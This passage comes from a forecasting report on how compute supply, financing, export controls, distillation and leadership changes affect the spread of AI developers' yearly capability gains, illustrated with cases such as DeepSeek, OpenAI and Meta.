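All these intervals describe past fleets, not future results. Of the 2025 intervals, Meta's is proportionally the widest, with an upper end 2.7 times the lower one. If Meta's research compute is uncertain by the same proportion, the formula above gives a standard deviation of only about 1.9 points in a year's gain.

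### Compute and the yearly gains

Year-end compute figures can be compared with the yearly gains because those gains are measured from July to July, and the end of the year falls near the middle of each period. At the end of 2024, Meta probably had slightly more compute for its leading models than Anthropic, and it had just built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train them. Meta gained 4.1 points in 2024–25, while Anthropic gained 13.0. The next year, Meta had a little over half of OpenAI's compute and gained 21.3 points, compared with OpenAI's 14.2. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute that year and gained 19.5 points, the most among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

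Across the five developers, compute at the end of 2025 had almost no correlation (0.06) with the gain in 2025–26. But with only five cases, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.87 to 0.89, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible. Growth in compute during 2025 had a stronger correlation with the gain, about 0.7, but its interval also includes zero, and trying several measures on five cases will probably produce one that fits.

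These correlations concern the average, while spread depends on how far each developer's gain is from the average gain. OpenAI and Google, the two developers with the most compute in both years, differed from the average gain of all developers by 3.6 points on average, and the other three differed by 6.4. This gap would be expected if ample compute narrows the range, but Meta's two large swings account for most of it. Without Meta, the 6.4 falls to 4.6. Even with Meta, chance would produce a gap like this more than one time in ten if the two groups had the same true spread.

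Meta also hired heavily between its bad year and its good one, so compute is not the only possible explanation for its swings. The five developers all have a lot of compute by world standards. Moonshot gained 16.8 points in 2025–26, but the estimates do not yet cover Chinese developers, whose supply of chips also depends on export controls.

### Kaplan's argument about algorithms

The size of a developer's computing fleet may be a poor guide to its capability gains, because compute affects capabilities less directly than many people assume. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a stronger model from the same compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced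 the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold used in some laws. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after initial training in which developers reward a model for successful answers. A commenter on that post noted that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more. Willison (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

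A training run of 10^26 operations is a small job for today's fleets. Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, running at a third of its peak 8-bit speed, could perform that many operations in about a day and a half. No developer would spread one run over chips in so many places, but a run of this size would leave much of the fleet's capacity free for other work.

Better methods can also improve results a lot without a better starting model. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. They scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. If that scale is similar to the public one, the total rise is about two standard deviations of a yearly gain.

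Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two claims are compatible because developers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips. Some methods also work well only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and much larger ones 4 times as efficient. A developer with few chips might test such a technique, see almost no benefit and drop it.

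If Kaplan is right, forecasters should focus less on a developer's largest training run and more on its research compute. The range for next year would then depend mainly on how unpredictable the research is, and compute would matter because it limits how many ideas a developer can test. A cut in research compute may take months to affect released models, so it could matter more for a two-year forecast than for a one-year forecast. Nobody has measured how much either effect changes the range.

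### Who can withdraw the chips

Owning chips protects a developer from losing them to another customer, but the owner is often a parent company with other uses for them. In May 2026 SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It later agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, but only because SpaceX was building so quickly. Colossus 1 alone added nearly a quarter to the fleet Anthropic had in December 2025.

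How a parent company allocates its chips adds some uncertainty, in both directions, to how much compute its AI developer will have. If Google raised DeepMind's share of its running chips from 46 to 60 percent, DeepMind would have 30 percent more compute without anyone building a data centre. A developer's share could just as easily fall, because parent companies have other uses for their chips. Google rents them to outside customers, and Meta needs them to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

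OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. OpenAI reportedly relies mostly on long contracts, and the research firm SemiAnalysis describes five years as typical. Such contracts protect a developer from price increases, such as the rise of about 30 percent in early 2026 reported in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but they don't guarantee that the chips will arrive on time. For example, Meta signed a $14.2 billion contract with the cloud company CoreWeave in 2025. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that in early 2026 Meta was paying at most about a third of the full yearly rate.

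Delays can affect several developers at once. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months. A developer that plans to quadruple its compute each year but runs one quarter late has 29 percent less than planned at any given time. If its research compute is also 29 percent below plan all year, the formula implies a loss of about 2 points.

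Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open-weight models, has much less secure terms. It rents space at Colossus 2 for $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end on 90 days' notice, according to *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* by the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch expects Reflection to have 0.12 gigawatts at the end of 2028, with a range from 0.01 to 0.6, a factor of 60. Thinking Machines, another start-up, has an agreement with Nvidia for at least one gigawatt, and its range is 0.15 to 1.8 gigawatts, a factor of 12. These ranges are judgements, and the two companies differ in more than their supply terms, but they show how much less certain a forecaster can be about a developer without a long commitment.

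Suppose a developer on such a lease would score 164 on average if it kept its chips, with a standard deviation of 5, but has a 20 percent chance of losing nearly all of them, which would lower its score by 10 points. This risk reduces its mean score to 162 and raises the standard deviation to 6.4. The chance of a score below 152 rises from under 1 percent to about 8 percent, while the chance of reaching 170 falls from 12 to 9 percent. Because the risk widens the range but makes a surprising advance less likely, someone who enters only the larger standard deviation into a normal curve will misjudge the chance of crossing a threshold. Estimating upper and lower quantiles separately avoids this mistake.

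### Financing as a common shock

Developers commit to pay for compute years before they know whether they will earn the money back. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. In a securities filing on November 2, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

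A commitment to buy computing power secures supply only while the developer can pay. If one developer's sales disappoint, it may have to renegotiate or cut its research, but this problem is specific to that developer. When investors and lenders become cautious about the whole industry, many developers face the same problem at once.

Investors' mood can change quickly, as it did in the autumn of 2026. Technology shares had their worst day in a year on November 5, as investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

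When share prices fall, developers keep the chips they already have, but their computing power will grow more slowly later if more expensive financing makes them postpone new orders. Google and Meta are partly protected because they can pay for much of their capacity with money from their other businesses. But Epoch AI notes that investment already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, including those that supply OpenAI and Anthropic.

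A financing shock that affects all developers equally adds more uncertainty to a group's average result than to one developer's. Suppose each developer's own shocks have a standard deviation of 5 points and the shared shock has a standard deviation of 3. Including the shared shock raises the standard deviation of one developer's result from 5 to 5.8, but raises that of the average of five developers from 2.2 to 3.7. The increase is larger for the average because the developers' own shocks partly offset one another, while the shared shock moves all their results in the same direction.

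Customer demand could cause a similar shortage of computing power. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In a shortage, developers would have to choose between serving customers and doing research, even with all their chips installed and paid for.

### What to record for a developer

A forecaster should separately record and date the amount of compute, its uses and the terms of supply. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes audited disclosures of how much compute a developer uses to serve customers, screen for misuse, improve capabilities and do other research, and how much sits idle. Anthropic has begun to report its own allocation, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For most developers,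 outsiders still have to estimate the research share from spending.

The table uses Anthropic as an example. The last column is a judgement based on the mechanisms above, because no one has measured how supply terms affect the range of a developer's future capabilities.

| What to record | Anthropic | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in use | 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (842,000–1,717,000) | Use it for the central forecast, but do not change the width |
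| Research share | Most compute spending in 2025, including training | Lower the central forecast if the share falls |
| Owner and exit terms | Nearly all rented, mainly from Amazon and Google, with SpaceX added in 2026 | Extend the lower half for chips that the owner can withdraw within the year |
| Largest site | About 470,000 H100-equivalents at an Amazon campus in Indiana | Allow for a long outage there |
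| Capacity on order | Amazon aimed to have one more gigawatt running in 2026 | Allow for a delay of a quarter or more |
| Means of payment | About $895 billion in commitments and a quarterly operating loss | Include a financing shock that also affects other developers |

Forecasters should keep these adjustments small because the 5 to 6 points measured from past gains already reflect the ordinary delays and shortages of those two years. The lower half of a developer's range should be longer only if its supply of computing power is clearly less secure than that of the developers in the record, as Reflection's is.

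## Export controls and other government restrictions

A government can cut off supplies to every developer in a country at once. Chinese developers have faced this risk since October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Their best models have stayed several months behind the frontier, but their yearly gains give no evidence that a Chinese developer's results range more widely than an American developer's.

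### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The 2022 rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which exchange data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2023 US officials restricted those too, by adding limits on a chip's total processing performance and performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024 US officials extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.

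Up to this point the main rules had only become stricter. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant partly to stop Chinese companies from using chips in other countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, two days before it was due to take effect, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration also banned H20 sales to China in April and allowed them again three months later, The Japan Times reported. Chinese officials then reportedly barred companies from buying the chip, according to GPS Daily's *The US China chip war in dates*.

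The more powerful H200 has had a similar history. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China, and the formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and capped shipments to China at half the volume shipped to US customers. A US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived by mid-July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

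On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule gave Chinese companies a way to obtain chips abroad, which US officials closed a year later, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. In its guidance of May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) maintained that companies headquartered in China had always needed licences, but it let data centres keep using the chips they already had. On November 16 the agency added restrictions on sales to overseas data centres and began to require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,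 according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Since July 2022, US officials have changed the chip export rules at least once each year, counting years from July to July. A one-year forecast that assumes today's rules will last is probably wrong about the rules, but it may still be right about a developer's capabilities.

### How much a rule change could widen the range

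An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, close to SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025. AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Each company's chips amount to less than 1 percent of Anthropic's fleet at the time.

Suppose a Chinese developer would gain 12.6 points on the ECI next year with its present chips, but there is an even chance that officials will release the stored chips and double its research compute. Under the formula Tadepalli describes, doubling research compute speeds up progress by 37 percent, which would add about 4.6 points. The possibility of a release therefore raises the expected gain by 2.3 points and has a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Combining this with an ordinary standard deviation of 5 points gives a total standard deviation of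 5.5.

So even a large, uncertain change in chip supply widens a one-year range by only about a tenth. The example overstates the effect, because it assumes that the chips would be running on the first day of the year. Over two or three years, the effect could be much larger.

### China's draft controls of October 2026

The Chinese government has also begun to restrict exports of AI technology. On October 16, 2026, it proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence and core government work. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country,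 according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

China's draft export controls apply when a company deploys a restricted AI model abroad, but not when foreign customers use it through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft was published.

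These rules limit what leaves China, so they should have little effect on what DeepSeek or Alibaba can build next year. Developers elsewhere that rely on Chinese methods could lose more, although the draft exempts technology that is already public. If Chinese developers responded by publishing fewer model weights, outsiders would also have less evidence of their capabilities.

### Competing claims about chip controls

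Export controls could lower a developer's results and put the best outcomes out of reach by limiting its supply of chips. They could also widen the lower half of the range by forcing developers onto unfamiliar Chinese chips, on which training runs are more likely to fail. Or scarcity could push developers towards more efficient methods and occasionally produce a surprisingly strong model. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* makes a related argument about hardware, that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance.

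The claim about lower results has the most support. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The gap on September 1, 2026 was 5.9 months, close to that average. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's list, scores 157.3, a level the frontier passed on March 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts the gap at Kimi K3's release in July at 4.4 to 5.3 months, depending on whether one counts from the frontier model just above or just below it. Using trend lines, the article puts the gap at 6.1 months. It also suggests that American developers were holding back stronger models, partly because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. If so, all these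 figures are too small.

The gap may have changed since the September list. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.7 points above Kimi K3, but Moonshot and Alibaba have also released newer models that are not on the list.

The gap in hardware is far larger than the gap in results. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

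Chinese developers have nevertheless improved at about the same pace as American ones. From July 2024 to July 2026, DeepSeek and Alibaba gained 29.0 points on average, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta gained 29.5. If controls have held Chinese developers back, the effect appears in the size of their lag rather than in their rate of improvement.

A lower average is enough to explain the absence of a Chinese model at the frontier, so that absence doesn't prove that controls cap the best outcomes. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is 8.2 points. A developer whose central forecast is that far below the frontier, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, has about a 7 percent chance of reaching it. If three such developers had independent results, there would be about a 43 percent chance that none of them reached it in four successive years.

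### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

DeepSeek is the best test of the claims about failed runs and surprising efficiency, because people have cited it as an example of both. The table shows its main releases on Epoch AI's September list and how far each lagged the first frontier model that scored at least as high.

| Model | Release date | ECI score | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 26, 2024 | 133.1 | 3.4 |
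| R1 | January 20, 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 |
| R1, updated | May 28, 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 29, 2025 | 145.0 | 5.5 |
| V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 |
| V4-Pro | April 24, 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5 |
| V4 Flash, updated | July 31, 2026 | 154.4 | 7.6 |
| V4 Pro, updated | August 13, 2026 | 155.2 | 6.2 |

Differences in how lag is defined can explain why R1's lag of 1.1 months is below the four-month minimum for all Chinese models. R1's lag was 4.3 months when counted from o1-mini, the last frontier model that it beat.

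R1 surprised many people, and its training was efficient. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 4.0 × 10^24 operations, while xAI used about 90 times as many for Grok 3, which scored slightly lower. Chinese developers also kept improving their models without larger training runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used about as many operations as R1 and scored 5.7 points higher.

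It is much less clear that the controls caused this efficiency. DeepSeek used H800 chips, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Nvidia could sell those legally until late 2023. R1 therefore shows what a good team could do with slightly weakened chips, but it is little evidence of what a team could do without Nvidia chips. DeepSeek also was not exceptionally efficient in the estimates by Mertens and colleagues, which put Microsoft far ahead of it.

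R1 was also less of an outlier than its reputation suggests. DeepSeek's gain in 2024–25, when it released R1, was the fourth largest among the seven developers, behind Alibaba, OpenAI and Google. The shift to reasoning models was a common shock that benefited most of the seven.

DeepSeek's reported difficulty training on Chinese chips is evidence for a longer lower tail. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had delayed R1's successor after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

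DeepSeek's progress slowed between the updated R1 and V4-Pro. It gained 7.3 points in 11 months, compared with 12.7 at the frontier's usual pace, and was more than 12 months behind the frontier just before V4-Pro came out. But the shortfall of 5.4 points is only about one standard deviation of an ordinary yearly gain. Meta had a worse year in 2024–25 even though export controls didn't restrict its purchases of American chips, so a slowdown like DeepSeek's does not require a special explanation.

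DeepSeek then recovered quickly. The V4 Flash update of July 31 scored 5.1 points above V4-Pro and brought DeepSeek's gain for 2025–26 close to the average for all nine developers. DeepSeek has also increased its use of Huawei's chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek says the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. Serving customers on Huawei chips can free Nvidia chips for research, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek can train a leading model without Nvidia.

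### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot compared

Chinese developers under the same export controls progressed at different rates in 2025–26, which suggests that the controls did not largely determine results. Moonshot gained 16.8 points, DeepSeek 12.4 and Alibaba 8.8. Alibaba gained least even though it was one of the ten companies with US approval to buy H200s, but so few chips had arrived by July that the approval can hardly have helped. Moonshot reached its score with a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, according to scaling01. Tight chip supply evidently did not stop Moonshot from attempting a much larger model.

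The three Chinese gains have a standard deviation of 4.0 points, compared with 6.3 for the five American developers. Three gains are too few to conclude that controls narrow the range, and the 95 percent interval for the Chinese figure runs from 2.1 to 25. That figure also depends heavily on the comparison date. It would be 5.1 with a cutoff one day earlier, before DeepSeek's July release, and 2.6 with a cutoff on August 31.

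This comparison is also subject to survivorship bias because it leaves out Baichuan and 01.AI. They may have dropped off the list partly because of chip shortages, but money, staff or a change of business may also have contributed. scaling01 acknowledges a similar problem with looking at the fastest-improving Chinese developers, whose risky bets may simply have worked out.

### Distillation as a supply that governments could cut

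Chinese developers may also depend on American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation can save a developer much of the work of finding good training data. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

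Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build a competitor. In talks with the US in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. According to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

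Public scores are not enough to settle this. scaling01 finds that since about August to October 2025, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. scaling01 suggests distillation as one possible cause, but also notes that catching up is easier than leading and that developers can tune their models to the skills this index tests.

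If distillation is important, developers that learn from the same American models should get more similar results while it continues, and a failed experiment should set them back less because they can copy what worked elsewhere. If American companies and officials stop it, all the Chinese developers that rely on it will lose ground together. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months because of the combined effect of export controls, immature chip software and action against distillation. Going from six months behind to nine would put them about 3.5 points further back at the frontier's recent pace, again less than one standard deviation of a yearly gain.

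### Setting the range for a restricted developer

The ECI record begins in 2023, after the first export controls, so it has no scores from unrestricted Chinese developers for comparison. It therefore cannot show whether the controls capped Chinese developers' best outcomes or lowered their average, or where DeepSeek would be without them.

A forecaster should start from the developer's own recent scores, which already reflect any harm the controls have done. Lowering the central forecast again because the developer is Chinese would count the same disadvantage twice. The standard deviation can stay at 5 to 6 points, since neither DeepSeek's slow stretch nor the comparison with Alibaba and Moonshot justifies a larger one.

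Decisions that could change the supply of chips or training data belong in separate scenarios, each with its own probability and central forecast. Releasing the stored H200s, for example, would raise the upper half of the range, while stricter enforcement against overseas data centres would extend the lower half. Companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain the licences that the November rule requires, according to Johnson, so some of the rule's effects should be visible by mid-February 2027.

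Government decisions on export controls and other restrictions affect Chinese developers at the same time. Like a financing shock, they therefore matter more for a forecast of the best Chinese model than for a forecast of DeepSeek alone.

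## Staff departures, hiring and changes of leadership

A change of staff or leadership usually affects one developer at a time, unlike a financing shock or an export rule. Studies of ordinary companies suggest that share returns are about 20 percent more variable when a founder is in charge, and that variability rises by a similar amount in the year after a board forces out a chief executive. Nobody has measured either effect on the capabilities of AI models. OpenAI, Meta and Google have each gone through a well-known upheaval since 2023, and each released a much stronger model within a year of it.

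### Powerful chief executives

When several executives have to agree, their decision is usually a compromise, and their mistakes partly cancel out. If two executives make independent errors of the same typical size, the average of their judgements typically has an error only 71 percent as large. A dominant leader does not have to compromise, so very good and very bad decisions should both be more common under one.

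Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested this idea on 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They used three signs of power: the chief executive founded the company, is the only executive on the board, or also holds the other top titles. They predicted each company's monthly share return from the movement of the whole market. Then they checked whether the unexplained part was larger, in either direction, at companies with powerful chief executives, which is the kind of test a predictor of spread has to pass.

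The unexplained part was 18.5 percent larger under a founder and 4.6 percent larger under a chief executive who was the only executive on the board. Over the whole period, founder-led companies' share returns were about 22 percent more volatile than those of similar companies. Whether the chief executive held several titles made no clear difference to share returns. Companies with powerful chief executives did not do worse on average, and they included both the best and the worst performers.

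The effect of the chief executive's power came almost entirely from industries where managers have a lot of freedom. In constrained industries, such as petroleum refining, it made virtually no difference. AI development is probably one of the freer industries, since the head of a developer can redirect thousands of chips and researchers to a new project.

Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick found a similar effect from narcissism in chief executives in a study of 111 computer hardware and software companies, summarised in Penn State's *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007). They compared signs of narcissism, such as the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, with the company's later results. Companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more often, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme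 and irregular results. Their average performance was generally no better or worse.

Some researchers doubt that such studies measure leadership at all. According to Board Agenda (2021), Arturo Bris and Maryam Zargari examined 3,692 chief executives at 2,103 companies and argued that earlier methods could not rule out chance. This objection is most serious for claims that particular leaders are good or bad. It matters less when comparing variability across hundreds of companies, although chance can still distort the results if the sample includes few founders. In the sample that Adams and colleagues used, founders ran the company in only 9 percent of company-years.

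Even if the founder effect is real, it can't do much to distinguish AI developers, because founders run at least seven of the nine in the table of yearly gains (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot). The usual standard deviation of 5 to 6 points therefore already reflects founder control, and adding another 22 percent for Meta because Mark Zuckerberg controls it would count founder control twice.

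### After a change at the top

A new leader could widen the range of capabilities a developer might reach, because nobody yet knows what that person will do or how well. *The Impact of CEO Turnover on Equity Volatility* (Clayton, Hartzell and Rosenberg, 2003) examined 872 changes of chief executive between 1979 and 1995. Share prices became more volatile after every type of change, even when the old leader left voluntarily and the successor came from inside the company. The increase was largest after forced departures, at 17 to 24 percent in the following year, and volatility remained higher for up to two years.

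The differences between types of departure suggest that volatility rises because of uncertainty about both the company's strategy and the successor's ability. Forced departures often mean that the board wants a new strategy, and they raised volatility about equally whether the successor came from inside or outside. After a voluntary departure, the strategy is more likely to continue, so the main unknown is the successor's ability, and outsiders raised volatility more than insiders did.

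In *CEO Ability and Stock Return Volatility* (NBER, 2013), Pan, Wang and Weisbach found a similar pattern in nearly 2,000 changes of chief executive between 1992 and 2006. They estimated that uncertainty about management quality contributes about 25 percent of share-price volatility at the time of a change. Volatility then declines, presumably as investors learn more about the new leader.

If a forced change of leadership widened a developer's capability range by 20 percent, a standard deviation of 5 ECI points would become 6. For a developer with a central forecast of 164, the chance of reaching 170 would rise from 12 to 16 percent. Even this modest increase may be too large, because share prices respond to expectations about all future profits, including those from products unrelated to AI models.

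Share prices can also move on news about staff long before anyone knows how it will affect a product. Kahn (2026) reports in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that Google's shares fell more than 5 percent on June 22, 2026, after two famous researchers announced they were leaving. By the end of September, Google had a model that matched OpenAI's best.

### The loss of a star scientist

Ordinary departures are hard to learn from because people often leave when work is going badly. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) avoided this problem in *Superstar Extinction* by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, since a colleague's declining output is very unlikely to cause a sudden death.

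"Superstar Extinction" compares 5,267 collaborators of eminent scientists who died with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors were still alive. The collaborators' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The decline became statistically significant only three to four years after the death. Output fell further among collaborators working on closely related subjects, but no further among those whose co-author had links to funding bodies. The paper concludes that the collaborators had mainly lost a source of ideas.

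This study measures only the average and does not report whether some collaborators did much better while others did much worse. A 5 percent fall for everyone would leave the range just as wide relative to the new average.

The average effect would be small at an AI developer. Under the formula described by Tadepalli, in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55, a 5 to 8 percent fall in everyone's output would slow research by about 3 to 4 percent. A developer that would have gained 14 points in a year would gain about half a point less. The comparison is loose, because most of these collaborators ran their own laboratories and had last published with the star years earlier. An AI team that works together every day might lose more output, and sooner. Unlike a researcher who dies, one who moves to a competitor also takes ideas there.

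| Study | Sample | Main result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | 336 companies, 1992–99 | Share returns about 22% more volatile under founders | Spread, with a separate check on the average |
| Chatterjee and Hambrick | 111 chief executives, 1992–2004 | More extreme results under narcissistic leaders, with a similar average | Spread and average |
| Clayton and colleagues | 872 changes of chief executive, 1979–95 | Share prices 17–24% more volatile in the year after a forced departure | Spread |
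| Azoulay and colleagues | 5,267 collaborators of 112 scientists | Output 5–8% lower, with no recovery | Average only |

### OpenAI after November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Altman returned within five days, under a mostly new board.

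Many senior researchers left over the following year. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, left in May 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder, went to Anthropic in August. In September, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure on the same day as the chief research officer and a vice president of research.

OpenAI's results show no obvious harm from its changes in staff and leadership. It gained only 2.6 points in 2023–24, the least of the four developers with a score, but that year's gains contain a lot of measurement error. OpenAI also started with the highest score because it had already released GPT-4, so the others had more room to catch up. In 2024–25 it gained 18.7 points, the same as Google and slightly less than Alibaba.

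Most of that gain came from reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, o1 scored 142.7 in December and o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. About three-quarters of the year's gain had come by December, less than three months after Murati's announcement.

OpenAI's gain in 2024–25 does not show that it could do without the people who left, because they had contributed much to the models released soon after their departure. The gain in 2025–26 is a better test. It was 14.2 points, slightly more than the average of 12.9. Any lasting damage from losing so many leaders was too small to distinguish from the ordinary scatter of 5 to 6 points.

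The five days in November are a separate forecasting problem. If the staff had carried out their threat, OpenAI would have kept its name, its existing models and some of its contracts but lost nearly everyone who knew how to build the next model. Anyone making a forecast that weekend needed to assign probabilities to two very different outcomes, the staff leaving and the staff staying. By the end of the month, a mass departure had become very unlikely.

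### Meta's rebuilding in 2025 and 2026

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to widespread disappointment. Meta's gain for 2024–25 was 4.1 points, the smallest among the seven developers. In June it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI operation.

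The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about nine months after the laboratory opened. It accounted for most of Meta's 21.3-point gain in 2025–26, the largest gain among the nine developers. The other eight gained 11.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7, so Meta's gain was about two standard deviations above their average.

Meta's gain is weaker evidence that the hiring helped than it seems, because Meta stands out partly for having the largest gain. Among nine developers with equal prospects, the one that does best by chance will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. Meta may also have rebounded partly because it started so far behind.

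Meta's estimated computing power grew about fourfold during 2025, which did not stand out against growth of 4.5 times at OpenAI, 3.8 times at Google and 5.7 times at Anthropic. Its hiring was much more unusual, so hiring is a better candidate than computing power for explaining an unusual year, though one case can't settle the matter.

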